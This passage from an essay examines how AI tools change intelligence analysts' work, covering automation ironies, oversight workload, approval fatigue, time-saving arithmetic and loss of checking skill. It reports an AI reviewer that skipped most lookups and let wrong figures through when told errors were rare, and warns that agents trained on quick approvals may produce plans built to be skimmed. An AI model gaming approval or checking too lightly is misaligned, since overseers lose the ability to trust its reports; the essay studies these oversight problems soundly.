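Hospitals have this problem too. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking properly. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed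 a clot that the software had not flagged, a radiologist and the software both found no clot in 54% of the repeat scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or the treatment may have worked.

Supporters of a handover fairly reply that if nobody can measure how well the software handles deception, nobody has measured how well the analyst handles it either, and her signature on a report doesn't make it accurate. That is a good reason not to assume that a human check is safe, but it doesn't show that the machine is better. An agency that relies on one machine everywhere also gives smugglers a single system to learn to beat.

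Another reply is to divide the work instead of having people check all of it. In a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar argued for separate roles for AI and radiologists. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said in the Radiological Society of North America's announcement, *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (RSNA, 2025). He also suggested that independent bodies certify the systems, and said that general medical AI able to do a senior trainee's routine work did not yet exist.

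AI has improved a great deal since then, and the range of work it can do alone will probably keep growing. A new model may well make fewer mistakes about silent tankers, but an agency that never finds out what the ships were doing won't know how many the model still makes.

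## How the analyst's role shrinks or changes

Intelligence agencies are giving software more of the analyst's work, including work whose quality is very hard to measure. People who worry that this will "displace" analysts don't always mean the same thing by the word.

*Task displacement* means that a machine does work an analyst used to do, such as finding tankers that have gone silent. *Displacement of authority* means that people consider only what the machine selects. *Job displacement* means that the employer keeps fewer analysts or stops hiring new ones.

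Losing a task, losing authority and losing a job can each happen without the others. Among analysts who keep their jobs, one who writes the six-hour rule herself and can still look at every ship on the map has given up a task but kept her authority. Another who still reads every track by hand has lost some authority if she must justify in writing any judgement that differs from the software's score.

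Authority is probably the easiest of these to lose without noticing. In the earlier vessel example, the detector flagged 10,094 of a million records for the analyst. She can decide freely about those, but the detector alone screened out the other 99%.

*From Tool to Agent* (2026), an interview study of people who work with AI, classifies workplace AI systems by who makes the decisions. An *assistant* leaves the decision to the worker, an *arbiter* makes consequential decisions that the worker then has to explain, and a *manager* directs the worker. If the tanker analyst has to explain to a ministry why the software picked out one ship and not another, she is working with an arbiter.

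### What automation leaves for people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what happens to a job after some of its tasks are automated. It covers the control rooms of process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge starts with designers, who may see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought much about supporting.

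Much of the remaining work is watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over is difficult because something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but has had little recent practice. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to step in at once must act on very little information.

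After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some employers make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that monitoring the computer is "an impossible task", even for an operator who never loses concentration. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than he can, yet he has to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than he can, and does it faster, he can't follow each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, his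 judgement is a poor way to check those results.

The job is also unpleasant because it is very boring yet carries a lot of responsibility. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

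Much of this carries over to intelligence work. Most silences on the tracking map have dull explanations, such as poor coverage. If software closes those cases, every case that reaches the analyst is a hard one. She loses the easier hours of her day, and she no longer sees the ordinary gaps that taught her what an odd one looks like. (Whether analysts measurably lose skill this way is a separate question.)

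The comparison between analysts and plant operators is weaker for taking over from the automation. An analyst usually has hours or days instead of seconds, and Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. But a plant failure eventually becomes obvious, while a wrong judgement about a tanker may never be discovered. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too late to correct. A fluent summary that omits the one port report that doesn't fit also hides its fault, so the analyst may not know that she should take over, even when she has time.

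### Software that helps to frame the problem

Bainbridge's operator knew what his plant was supposed to produce, whereas part of an analyst's job is to work out what the problem is. Language models now take part in that work too. In June 2026, a researcher at the US National Intelligence University explored the consequences in the CIA's journal, Studies in Intelligence, whose articles give their authors' views, not the agency's.

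On this account, earlier technology mostly changed what went into analysis, through new sensors, more data and faster processing. People still weighed the evidence and argued about what it meant. Generative AI also generates hypotheses and explanations, so it can shape how an analyst frames a problem and which options she considers before she reaches a conclusion. Colleagues influence each other this way too, but software can do it repeatedly and on a much larger scale. The analyst is no longer the only one interpreting the data and becomes "an arbiter of synthetic cognition", someone who judges the hypotheses and explanations the software generates.

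*From Tool to Agent*, by contrast, describes the AI as the arbiter. An analyst is the arbiter if she can go back to the raw data and reach a different answer, but calling her that overstates her role if she can only accept or reject a finished draft.

The essay also predicts that junior analysts will get less mentoring. They learn to think by discussing their work with senior analysts. A junior on the tanker desk used to bring her supervisor a rough timeline and two hypotheses, and he would ask why she had ruled out a faulty transponder. If she now brings him a tidy draft with four hypotheses, he has less reason to ask, and she may not know the answer if he does.

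Analysts may also dissent less, because models could push them towards the most common interpretation. Suppose five analysts each have an even chance of overlooking the possibility that a captain is hiding from pirates. If they work separately, all five will overlook it about 3% of the time. If they all rely on one model's list of hypotheses, and the list omits that possibility half of the time, all five will overlook it half of the time.

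The essay has no measurements of analysts to support these arguments. It also asserts that AI cannot think, on the grounds that a language model, if asked, will output a statement that it cannot generate new knowledge. A model's description of itself is poor evidence for that. The argument about the analyst's role doesn't depend on this claim and would arguably be stronger without it, since a model that produced original and useful hypotheses would take over more of the framing.

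In *Who's Sense is This?*, a three-page workshop position paper, Cheng and Houben (2026) raise a similar worry about timing. They cite earlier research on groups making sense of evidence together, which found that when someone presented an insight too early, others risked focusing on it without examining its quality. Cheng and Houben argue that AI will usually be the one to do this, because it turns a user's vague thoughts into a clear statement within seconds. In a criminal investigation, it might link clues into a convincing story even though part of the chain of evidence is missing.

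The paper presents no new data, and one of its inferences partly weakens its argument. It infers from two earlier studies that people tend to reject algorithms when a bad decision would do harm and favour them when little is at stake. If so, intelligence analysts might resist early suggestions better than someone planning a holiday would.

In *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six experienced analysts about the decisions they make during an analysis task. They concluded that designers of AI systems need to understand how analysts gain expertise, so that the software doesn't get in the way. This lends some support to the concern about mentoring, but six interviews can't show how often software gets in the way.

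*The impact of AI on intelligence analysis* (Vogel, Reid and colleagues, 2021) uses interviews to examine AI as both a collaborator and a manager. Software that helps an analyst search can also record what she opened, how long she read it and what she skipped. Her managers could use this record to rate her or decide what she works on next. An analyst might then lose control of her working day while keeping full control of her judgements. The interviews predate the spread of chatbots, so they are evidence of concerns that analysts' workplaces already raised, but provide little evidence about today's tools.

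### Delegation and speed

Intelligence work was a form of delegation long before it used software. *AI and expertise*, a September 2026 essay in *Studies in Intelligence* by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as decision-makers handing over their senses and sense-making to a service. A minister can't attend another government's private meetings or watch its missile sites, so he relies on people who can find out about them.

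When a minister delegates work to an analyst and she passes it to software, the work has been delegated twice. She delegates for much the same reason he does, because she can't do it all herself, so it would be odd to object to delegation as such. But the minister can ask the analyst why she believes, for example, that a tanker took on oil, and this helps him only if she did enough of the reasoning to answer. He may also not know that she used software.

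Automated tools could let policymakers bypass the analyst. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* describes platforms on which policymakers interact with intelligence themselves instead of waiting for a finished product. An analyst whose minister puts questions directly to the software may keep her post and most of her tasks but lose much of her influence.

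Edmondson's *Judgment Under Tempo*, another September essay in the same journal, focuses more on speed. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms reward work that is fast and easy to read, which can gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. Nobody intends this, and it rarely shows up as an immediate error.

Suppose one analyst reports on Tuesday that a tanker probably took on oil, and another takes until Friday to report that the evidence is inconclusive. Both may have done their jobs well, but the first report is quicker to read and easier to act on, and a system that tracks output will favour analysts who write more reports like it. After a few years, the agency may have fewer people willing to write the second kind. Edmondson, like Martin, is making an argument rather than reporting an experiment.

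People may learn less from a display that is easy to read. Bainbridge cited research suggesting that people remember data better when they have had to work out its meaning. She wondered how much operators would learn about their plant from a display so clear that they never had to think about what it showed.

Other writers in the journal fear that agencies are changing too slowly. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that without change the intelligence community could become obsolete before it realises it. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination should happen at the same time and adapt to each other, instead of happening in sequence. That would suit a fast-moving crisis, but it would also remove the natural pause between collecting evidence and reporting on it, when an analyst is most likely to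 notice that something doesn't fit.

### What agencies have done so far

ExecutiveBiz's *How Agentic AI Is Becoming the IC's Most Critical New Capability* reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described the agency's planned AI "coworkers" at an event in April 2026. They will be built into the agency's analytics platform and help with basic tasks such as drafting and editing. Ellis said they would not replace human analysts or "do the thinking for our analyst", but he expects the agency to treat AI as "an autonomous mission partner" within ten years, with officers managing teams of AI agents.

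An analyst with a drafting assistant still writes reports, while an officer who manages AI agents mostly reads the reports those agents write. Developments Today's *The CIA is describing a future of hybrid human-AI intelligence work* suggests that analysts may come to spend as much time directing machines as writing assessments, although this is the news site's guess.

Drafting is also harder to separate from thinking than Ellis's promise implies. An analyst who writes her own sentence about the tanker has to choose between "probably" and "possibly", and may find that she can't defend either. If the draft already contains "probably", she starts from that word instead of choosing one herself.

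Other American agencies are moving in the same direction:

- The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, wants AI to help its analysts sift data. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, reports its cybersecurity chief's expectation that tasks now taking days or weeks will go "much faster". The agency also planned a reorganisation from October, with a new centre for AI, according to Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*.
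- The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, is making AI and data management part of its core job expectations and changing how it trains both new and existing staff, as Novelly (2026), in *AI skills are becoming part of the hiring baseline*, reports.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency has put a language model called ChatDIA on a top-secret network, and all 18 US intelligence agencies use Osiris, a CIA system that summarises public material, according to ExecutiveBiz.

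A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the agencies to acquire and deploy AI faster. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said the agency can't wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. That is true of any technology, but the agency can correct course only if it finds out when it has gone wrong, which is difficult for judgements that nobody can check.

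Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals agency, GCHQ, commissioned research on how to tell senior decision-makers that AI contributed to an assessment. CETaS's *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* presents the results of the project, which ran for seven months in 2023 and 2024. SCSP and ASPI's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a think-tank report on American and Australian intelligence, recommended recruiting highly trained people and retraining existing staff. It also suggested that the two countries share what they learn about managing teams of people and machines.

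These plans and reports show that tasks are moving to software and that job descriptions are changing. They contain much less information about who has authority. For example, an announcement that a tool "summarises" public material doesn't show whether analysts still look at what the summary left out.

### Posts and junior roles

No publicly available data seem to show how many intelligence jobs AI has removed or created. Ellis has said that AI won't replace analysts, but an agency could keep that promise and still hire fewer junior analysts. The geospatial agency's new expectations affect who gets hired, but not necessarily how many people.

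The closest general evidence is about young workers. *As AI Raises Questions About Jobs, Veterans Offer a Way Forward* (Ambrogio, 2026) cites a Stanford study that found employment had fallen by 13% since late 2022 among people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed roles. More senior workers, and young people in less exposed roles, did not see the same fall. This is an association, so other causes may have contributed. Because the study wasn't about analysts, and Ambrogio notes that militaries are slower than companies to cut roles, the figure can't substitute for data on intelligence agencies or on the companies that employ security and fraud analysts.

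*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) simulated a staffing cut by having a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, choose which post to remove from a British public-sector data team of eight. The model chose one of two posts in the same data analyst role. About 26 of that role's 37 weekly hours went on routine reports, dashboards and charts, which the model judged current AI could largely produce.

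After excluding the tasks that, by its estimate, AI could take over, the model calculated about 182 hours of work a week for the remaining seven people, who had 259 hours between them. The 77-hour difference equals about two more full-time posts. A manager looking for savings would notice that, although the hours were spread over several roles and grades. The exercise involved no real job losses and relied on an AI model's estimate of what AI can do, so it shows how such a decision might go, not how often employers make it.

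Forecasts of new jobs are equally speculative. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) predicts demand for people with titles such as "Agentic System Monitor" and "AI Incident Manager". But its forecasts of job losses rest on three assumed rates at which exposed workers' roles are reduced, and it states that no empirical precedent exists for choosing among them.

### Do analysts gain time for judgement?

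Supporters of the tools, such as CSIS, expect analysts to spend the time they save on difficult questions. The Cipher Brief argues that trusted judgement will become more valuable as information moves faster. Both ideas are plausible. If anyone can get a summary of two hundred port reports in a minute, the ability to judge whether the summary is reliable will be scarcer than the ability to produce one.

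Whether analysts keep the time that automation saves depends on their employer. Suppose a team of five works 200 hours a week, spending 80 hours on 160 routine cases and 120 hours on 40 hard ones, and then software takes over all the routine cases.

| What the agency does | Analysts | Hard cases per week | Hours per hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 5 | 40 | 3 |
| Keeps the staff and the caseload | 5 | 40 | 5 |
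| Keeps the staff and adds hard cases | 5 | about 67 | 3 |
| Keeps the caseload and cuts staff | 3 | 40 | 3 |

Analysts get more time for each judgement only at the agency that keeps both its staff and its caseload, and they lose some of that time if they have to supervise the software. If the team spent 40 hours a week on supervision, each hard case would get four hours instead of five.

Some agencies may well prefer more output. Eric Miller, an adviser on public-source intelligence at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said the agency also needs to automate how it sends reports out, because "if we're creating more products, we need to get it out even quicker", according to ExecutiveBiz. Producing more reports doesn't give an analyst more time to think about each one, though more reports may be what the agency's customers need.

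Supporters need tests like Nitzl and colleagues' experiment with German soldiers. Any time the language-model tool saved the soldiers on short factual questions could have gone to the questions that called for a longer argument, but they did no measurably better on those. However, a half-hour test might easily have missed a benefit that appears over months.

Researchers could run a stronger test by giving the software to randomly chosen teams and keeping staff and caseloads the same across all teams. They could then compare how many hours analysts spend on hypotheses and evidence, and how accurate their judgements are on questions whose answers later become known. They could also count how often a final report contains a correct explanation that the software had not proposed. If that number fell towards zero, analysts would be adding little of their own, even if they had more time.

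Some of the evidence could come from the tools. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that a finished report usually leaves out the alternatives an analyst considered and how she weighed her sources. It argues that AI tools now let her record each step, so that others can search and audit her reasoning. Such a log would make her judgements easier to assess, but it would also give managers more material for monitoring her. If the software fills in the log, an entry for "alternative hypotheses considered" may show only that the software listed some, so the log would need to record which steps the analyst took herself.

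## The oversight work that delegation creates

The 40 hours a week that the five-analyst team spent on supervision was an assumption. A real figure is hard to find because oversight work mostly comes in small pieces that don't appear on a timesheet. The table lists these pieces in roughly the order an analyst meets them, using the case of an agent that summarises port reports and drafts assessments of silent tankers.

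| Task | For the tanker analyst | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and learning the tool | Compares three products and takes a course on one | Once per tool |
| Tuning it | Changes the six-hour alarm to eight because fishing boats trip it | When the software or the traffic changes |
| Wording requests | Tells the agent which ships, months and sources to use | Every item or batch |
| Checking outputs | Compares the draft with the ship's track | Every item |
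| Tracing sources | Finds the port report behind a sentence about cargo | Every important claim |
| Correcting | Fixes a wrong date or redoes the assessment | Every error she finds |
| Approving steps | Lets the agent search another agency's database | Several times per item |
| Documenting | Records what the agent wrote and what she changed | Every item |

Analysts have always done some of this work, such as recording their sources and correcting their own mistakes. But when the agent writes a sentence about a tanker's cargo, the analyst has to find out which report it came from, which she would already know if she had written it herself.

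### Setting up and checking

Analysts must spend time learning a tool before it saves them any, and they may have to do this repeatedly as new tools arrive. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) advise the service to respect "tool fatigue" among its staff. They recommend being selective about new AI tools and preferring those that fit existing ways of working and need less training support. They also want analysts to understand the limits of a system's training data so that they can anticipate its errors. Understanding those limits should make checking more effective, but it adds to what analysts have to learn.

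Analysts do much of their learning while checking a system's answers. Dstl points out that they often compare these with answers from elsewhere, and so learn about the system as well as the world. If the system doesn't show how it reached its answer, they trust it less and the work slows down. The analysts who felt they were "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius" were using AI like this, which didn't express its decisions as a person would. Dstl accepts that AI can shorten a decision from weeks to minutes, but expects people to use some of the time saved to work out why the AI gave its answer. It doesn't consider this time wasted, because the decision may be better as a result.

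People also check work that nobody assigned them to check. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes software that turned code reviewers' comments into suggested fixes. In a randomised trial, reviewers who saw the suggestions spent 5.5% longer looking at the code, because they felt responsible for checking them too. The designers then collapsed the fixes on the reviewer's screen and showed them in full only to the code's author. In a second trial, the extra review time disappeared.

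### Approving an agent's steps

Many agents stop to ask permission, which can create oversight work before they have produced anything to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep receiving these requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Suppose an agent asks for approval six times while preparing each of 40 drafts. An analyst who spends a minute on each of the 240 requests needs four hours. If she spends five seconds on each, she needs 20 minutes, but she hardly has time to consider whether, for example, the agent should be searching a particular database.

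Even a minute may be too little time to judge a request properly. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this requires understanding the task as an expert would, remembering the agent's plan and knowing what the agent has already done. Meanwhile, the agent produces reasoning, search results and messages to other programs faster than the approver can read them. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, some experienced programmers cope by assuming that an agent will follow its plan.

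Quick approvals may also affect later versions of the software. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train on them, they may end up with agents whose plans are easy to skim and approve. They argue from earlier research and present no new experiment. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise.

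### The time balance

Whether delegation saves time depends on how these tasks compare with the work they replace. For a batch of *N* items:

time saved = *N* × (*m* − *r* − *e* × *w*) − *F*

Here *m* is the number of minutes an item takes by hand, and *r* is the number of minutes a person spends on the machine's version, including requests, checks, approvals and records. The share of outputs with errors is *e*, and each faulty output takes *w* minutes to rework. *F* is the time spent on upkeep, such as training and tuning, which doesn't depend on the number of items.

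Suppose the tanker analyst needs 100 summaries a month that would each take her 15 minutes to write by hand. One in ten of the machine's summaries needs 20 minutes of rework, an average of two minutes per summary, and upkeep takes 300 minutes a month. If she reviews each summary for six minutes, she saves seven minutes on each, or 700 minutes a month, which upkeep reduces to 400. She breaks even if each review takes ten minutes, and if it takes twelve, she loses 200 minutes a month.

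Whether the tool saves time also depends on the number of items. If each review takes six minutes, the analyst needs 43 summaries a month to make up for the time spent on upkeep. If each takes twelve minutes, she needs 300. A tool that saves time at a busy desk could therefore waste it at a quiet one.

A more accurate model reduces the rework but not necessarily the review. If the model never made a mistake and she still spent twelve minutes reviewing each summary, she would only break even. Lijo (2026) makes a similar calculation in *Counting the Bandages* for GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks. On average, an expert takes 404 minutes to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review a finished one. If someone reviews every output, the work can't get more than about 3.7 times faster, even with a perfect model that answers instantly. OpenAI's announcement described models as roughly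 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the model's time.

### Errors that make the saving look bigger

The example assumed that the analyst finds every error, however long she spends on review. Suppose instead that her six-minute review finds only five of the ten wrong summaries. She then spends 100 minutes on rework instead of 200, and her saving for the month rises from 400 minutes to 500, so the tool looks better because she missed errors. If she would have made no errors working by hand, and each of the five missed errors later takes someone more than 100 minutes to sort out, fixing them takes more time than the tool saved.

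Lijo tells a story about the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once, then spent two minutes bandaging his throat. Lijo argues that studies of AI often measure the time saved on a task but leave out the time spent dealing with errors. He proposes that researchers audit the finished work from both groups, with and without AI, and report how much time each error can take up before the tool stops saving time. In the summaries example, this is 100 minutes.

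An earlier experiment with management consultants allows the same calculation. On a problem chosen because AI handled it badly, consultants working alone took an average of 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. That is a 30% time saving if the extra errors are ignored. By Lijo's calculation, the tool saved time only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to catch and correct. GPT-4 is now very old, and a current model might well solve that problem.

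Better models should greatly reduce oversight work if people adjust their checking correctly. In Lijo's mathematical model, a worker keeps looking for an error until another minute of checking is expected to save less than a minute. Suppose an existing error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to fix, while a missed error wastes 600 minutes. The worker should then check each output for about 12 minutes if the AI is wrong in 10% of outputs, and for less than a minute if it is wrong in 1%.

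In both cases, about 0.85% of her finished work contains an error, because further checking isn't worthwhile once an error is that unlikely, whatever the AI's initial error rate. A better AI makes her faster but not more accurate, until its own error rate falls below 0.85% and she no longer needs to check at all.

A worker who wrongly believes that the model with the 10% error rate errs only 1% of the time will also check for less than a minute. She spends about 12 minutes less per item than she would with proper checking. But about 8.5% of her work goes out with an error, and once those errors are counted, her organisation is 33.5 minutes worse off per item.

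Lijo tested this last prediction on an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs, each with nine financial figures, and could look up the data behind them. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a planted error. When the reviewer knew this, it let none through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs had a wrong figure. The reviewer was following costs written into its instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence about people. But it suggests that an analyst who hands the checking to a second program must still find out how often the first one is wrong.

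### Lighter review at a software company

Company records offer some of the best evidence of what happens to checking when output rises. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the company's logs to follow 802 developers and count their *pull requests*, proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review.

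The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46, and that company-wide changes account for the rest of the increase. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
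|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

So part of the gain came with less human checking. It is less clear whether this did any harm. Developers undid or later fixed changes no more often than before, which may mean that the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or that the human reviews had not been catching much. He and colleagues call these coarse measures of quality, and they would not detect code that works today but is hard to maintain. An intelligence agency would have even less to go on, because a wrong assessment doesn't fail visibly the way software can.

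### How many agents one person can supervise

A person who isn't needed while an agent works can start another one. Robotics researchers use a simple formula, called *fan-out*, for the number of machines that one person can keep busy:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

*Neglect time* is how long an agent can work usefully without attention. *Interaction time* is how long a person then needs to check its work and restart it. If the tanker analyst's agent works for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of her time, she can attend to four others while it runs, so she can supervise five in total. If each interaction takes 20 minutes, she can supervise two.

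This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the agents never need her at the same moment, that she has no other work, and that she instantly remembers what each one was doing. If she needs an extra five minutes to catch up each time, she can supervise three agents instead of five.

An agent that works for longer without help won't always let her supervise more agents. If each agent runs for 40 minutes instead of 20 but leaves twice as much to check, the interaction time doubles too, and she can still supervise only five. She could raise the number much more quickly by checking less. If she cut each five-minute check to two minutes, she could run eleven agents, and an employer who counted only the agents would think she had become more than twice as productive.

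### Busier days

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a 200-person technology company for eight months in 2025. Ye watched employees at work and conducted more than 40 interviews. In an account by Laura Counts, Ye describes three ways AI made work more intense. Employees took on tasks that someone else would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent requests to the AI during lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also worked on several things at once, and some ran several agents.

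Managers often had not asked for this. Employees described momentum and felt able to do more, but looking back over a longer period, some said they felt busier and less able to switch off. Willison (2026), a programmer who discussed the study on his blog, found the productivity gains from language models exhausting in his own work. Ye expects constant switching to impair people's judgement and lead to more errors. That seems likely but is still a prediction, and the study covers one company whose employees had unusually wide access to AI.

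Other research suggests that not everyone experiences this. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds that workers take part of the gain as shorter hours, which may partly explain why the gain doesn't appear in total output figures. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites research in which about 8% of Danish chatbot users reported entirely new tasks because of AI, and 17% did where employers actively promoted the tools. Danish users mostly spent the time they saved on other work, not leisure.

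The Danish figures may understate oversight work, because someone who now spends an hour a day proofreading a chatbot's drafts might not call proofreading an entirely new task. The difference between 8% and 17% also doesn't prove that employers' efforts created the extra tasks, since employers who promote AI may be changing many other things at the same time.

### Timed tasks and remembered savings

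People can be badly wrong about how much time a tool saves them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, showed this in a trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on large software projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.

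The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Both the 20% and 19% figures rely on the programmers' own reports. They estimated the 20% from memory at the end, while the 19% comes from times they logged for each task, some of which the researchers compared with screen recordings.

The recordings show that when the programmers could use AI, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 with it, that is roughly 11 minutes of review and cleanup and 5 of waiting. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

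The average may hide a lot of variation. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that total hours rose by about 24%, which is higher than 19% mainly because the programmers' times varied more when they could use AI. The data are also compatible with AI having helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. Each programmer did each task only once, either with or without access to AI, so nobody can know how long it would have taken under the other condition.

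These results are for the AI of early 2025, which is far behind today's. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the first trial. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Either result could be due to chance, but METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI, and others refused to take part.

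Running several agents also made time measurements less reliable, because developers worked on something else while an agent was busy and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. The same problem affects the time balance. The agent's 20 minutes count as time spent on the task if an analyst sits and watches it, but not if she reads another report in the meantime.

People report much larger gains in recent surveys. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found that people typically believed AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Value could rise less than speed if people spend some of the time they save on less important tasks. METR's staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group in the survey, possibly because they remembered the first trial.

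### Scientists and their untested ideas

Like analysts, scientists form hypotheses and test them against evidence, so their work is closer to an analyst's than most programming is. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 active scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research.

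Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) adds that the seven hours is an average only for scientists who reported a net saving, so it excludes those who broke even or lost time. Nearly half of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of the gain verifying the AI's output, which is more than an hour and 45 minutes for someone who gained seven hours.

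The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up the earlier stages of research, the delay moves to experiments and checking. An intelligence desk could face the same backlog if an agent suggests ten explanations for a tanker's silence in the time it takes an analyst to rule out one. The survey relies on scientists' memory, and METR's developers got the direction of the effect wrong when they relied on theirs. Most of the survey's authors also work for Google or Google DeepMind. Both limitations make the seven-hour figure less certain, but the authors have no obvious reason to exaggerate the backlog.

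Usage logs show part of the checking more directly. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example by asking for a clarification, a check or a revision. They followed up more often when a request needed more expertise. The logs don't record whether scientists checked the other answers by opening a paper or running an experiment, so the true amount of checking could be much higher.

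### What is missing for analysts

No public study seems to have measured both the time that automated pattern detection saves intelligence analysts and the time it adds. Nitzl and colleagues gave all their soldiers the same 30 minutes, so the experiment could show whether the tool improved their answers but not whether it saved time. The Swedish screening trial measured a 44% fall in radiologists' workload, but that figure counts readings and leaves out the time spent setting up and maintaining the software.

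Dstl tried to measure the effect of AI on intelligence analysis and found controlled experiments less helpful than it had hoped. Few military analysts are free to take part, and researchers rarely know what would have happened if an analyst had made a different decision. Dstl suggests a short NASA questionnaire on how demanding people find their work, which analysts can fill in before they start using AI and at intervals afterwards. This would record how demanding the work feels, but METR's first trial is a reason not to use the answers to calculate hours.

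The results for programmers may be too favourable to apply to analysts. A programmer can run automatic tests on an agent's code in seconds, though the tests may miss some faults. An analyst checking whether a tanker took on oil has to reopen the track, the images and the port reports, and reconsider what else could explain them. That is most of what she would have done without the agent, so *r* comes close to *m* and the agent saves little time.

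## Loss of skill among the people who must check

If checking an agent's report on a tanker means redoing most of the work, an analyst can catch the agent's mistakes only if she can still do that work herself. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument about control rooms to AI agents. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of these systems weakens the skills needed to check them.

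Even a moderate loss of skill can make human review worthless. Suppose a machine gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. A reviewer who fixes 40% of its errors and wrongly overturns 3% of its correct outputs removes 40 errors and adds 27. If lack of practice means she fixes only 25% of the errors, she removes 25 and still adds 27.

An analyst may lack a skill because it has faded from disuse or because she never acquired it. Someone who read raw ship tracks for ten years before the software came may need only some practice to recover the skill, but a recruit who has only ever approved drafts would have to learn it from the start. An agency may also be slow to notice that its recruits aren't learning. If a desk of ten analysts replaces one a year, then after five years half of them will still be people who learned the work by hand, and they may catch errors that their successors would miss.

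### What pilots forget

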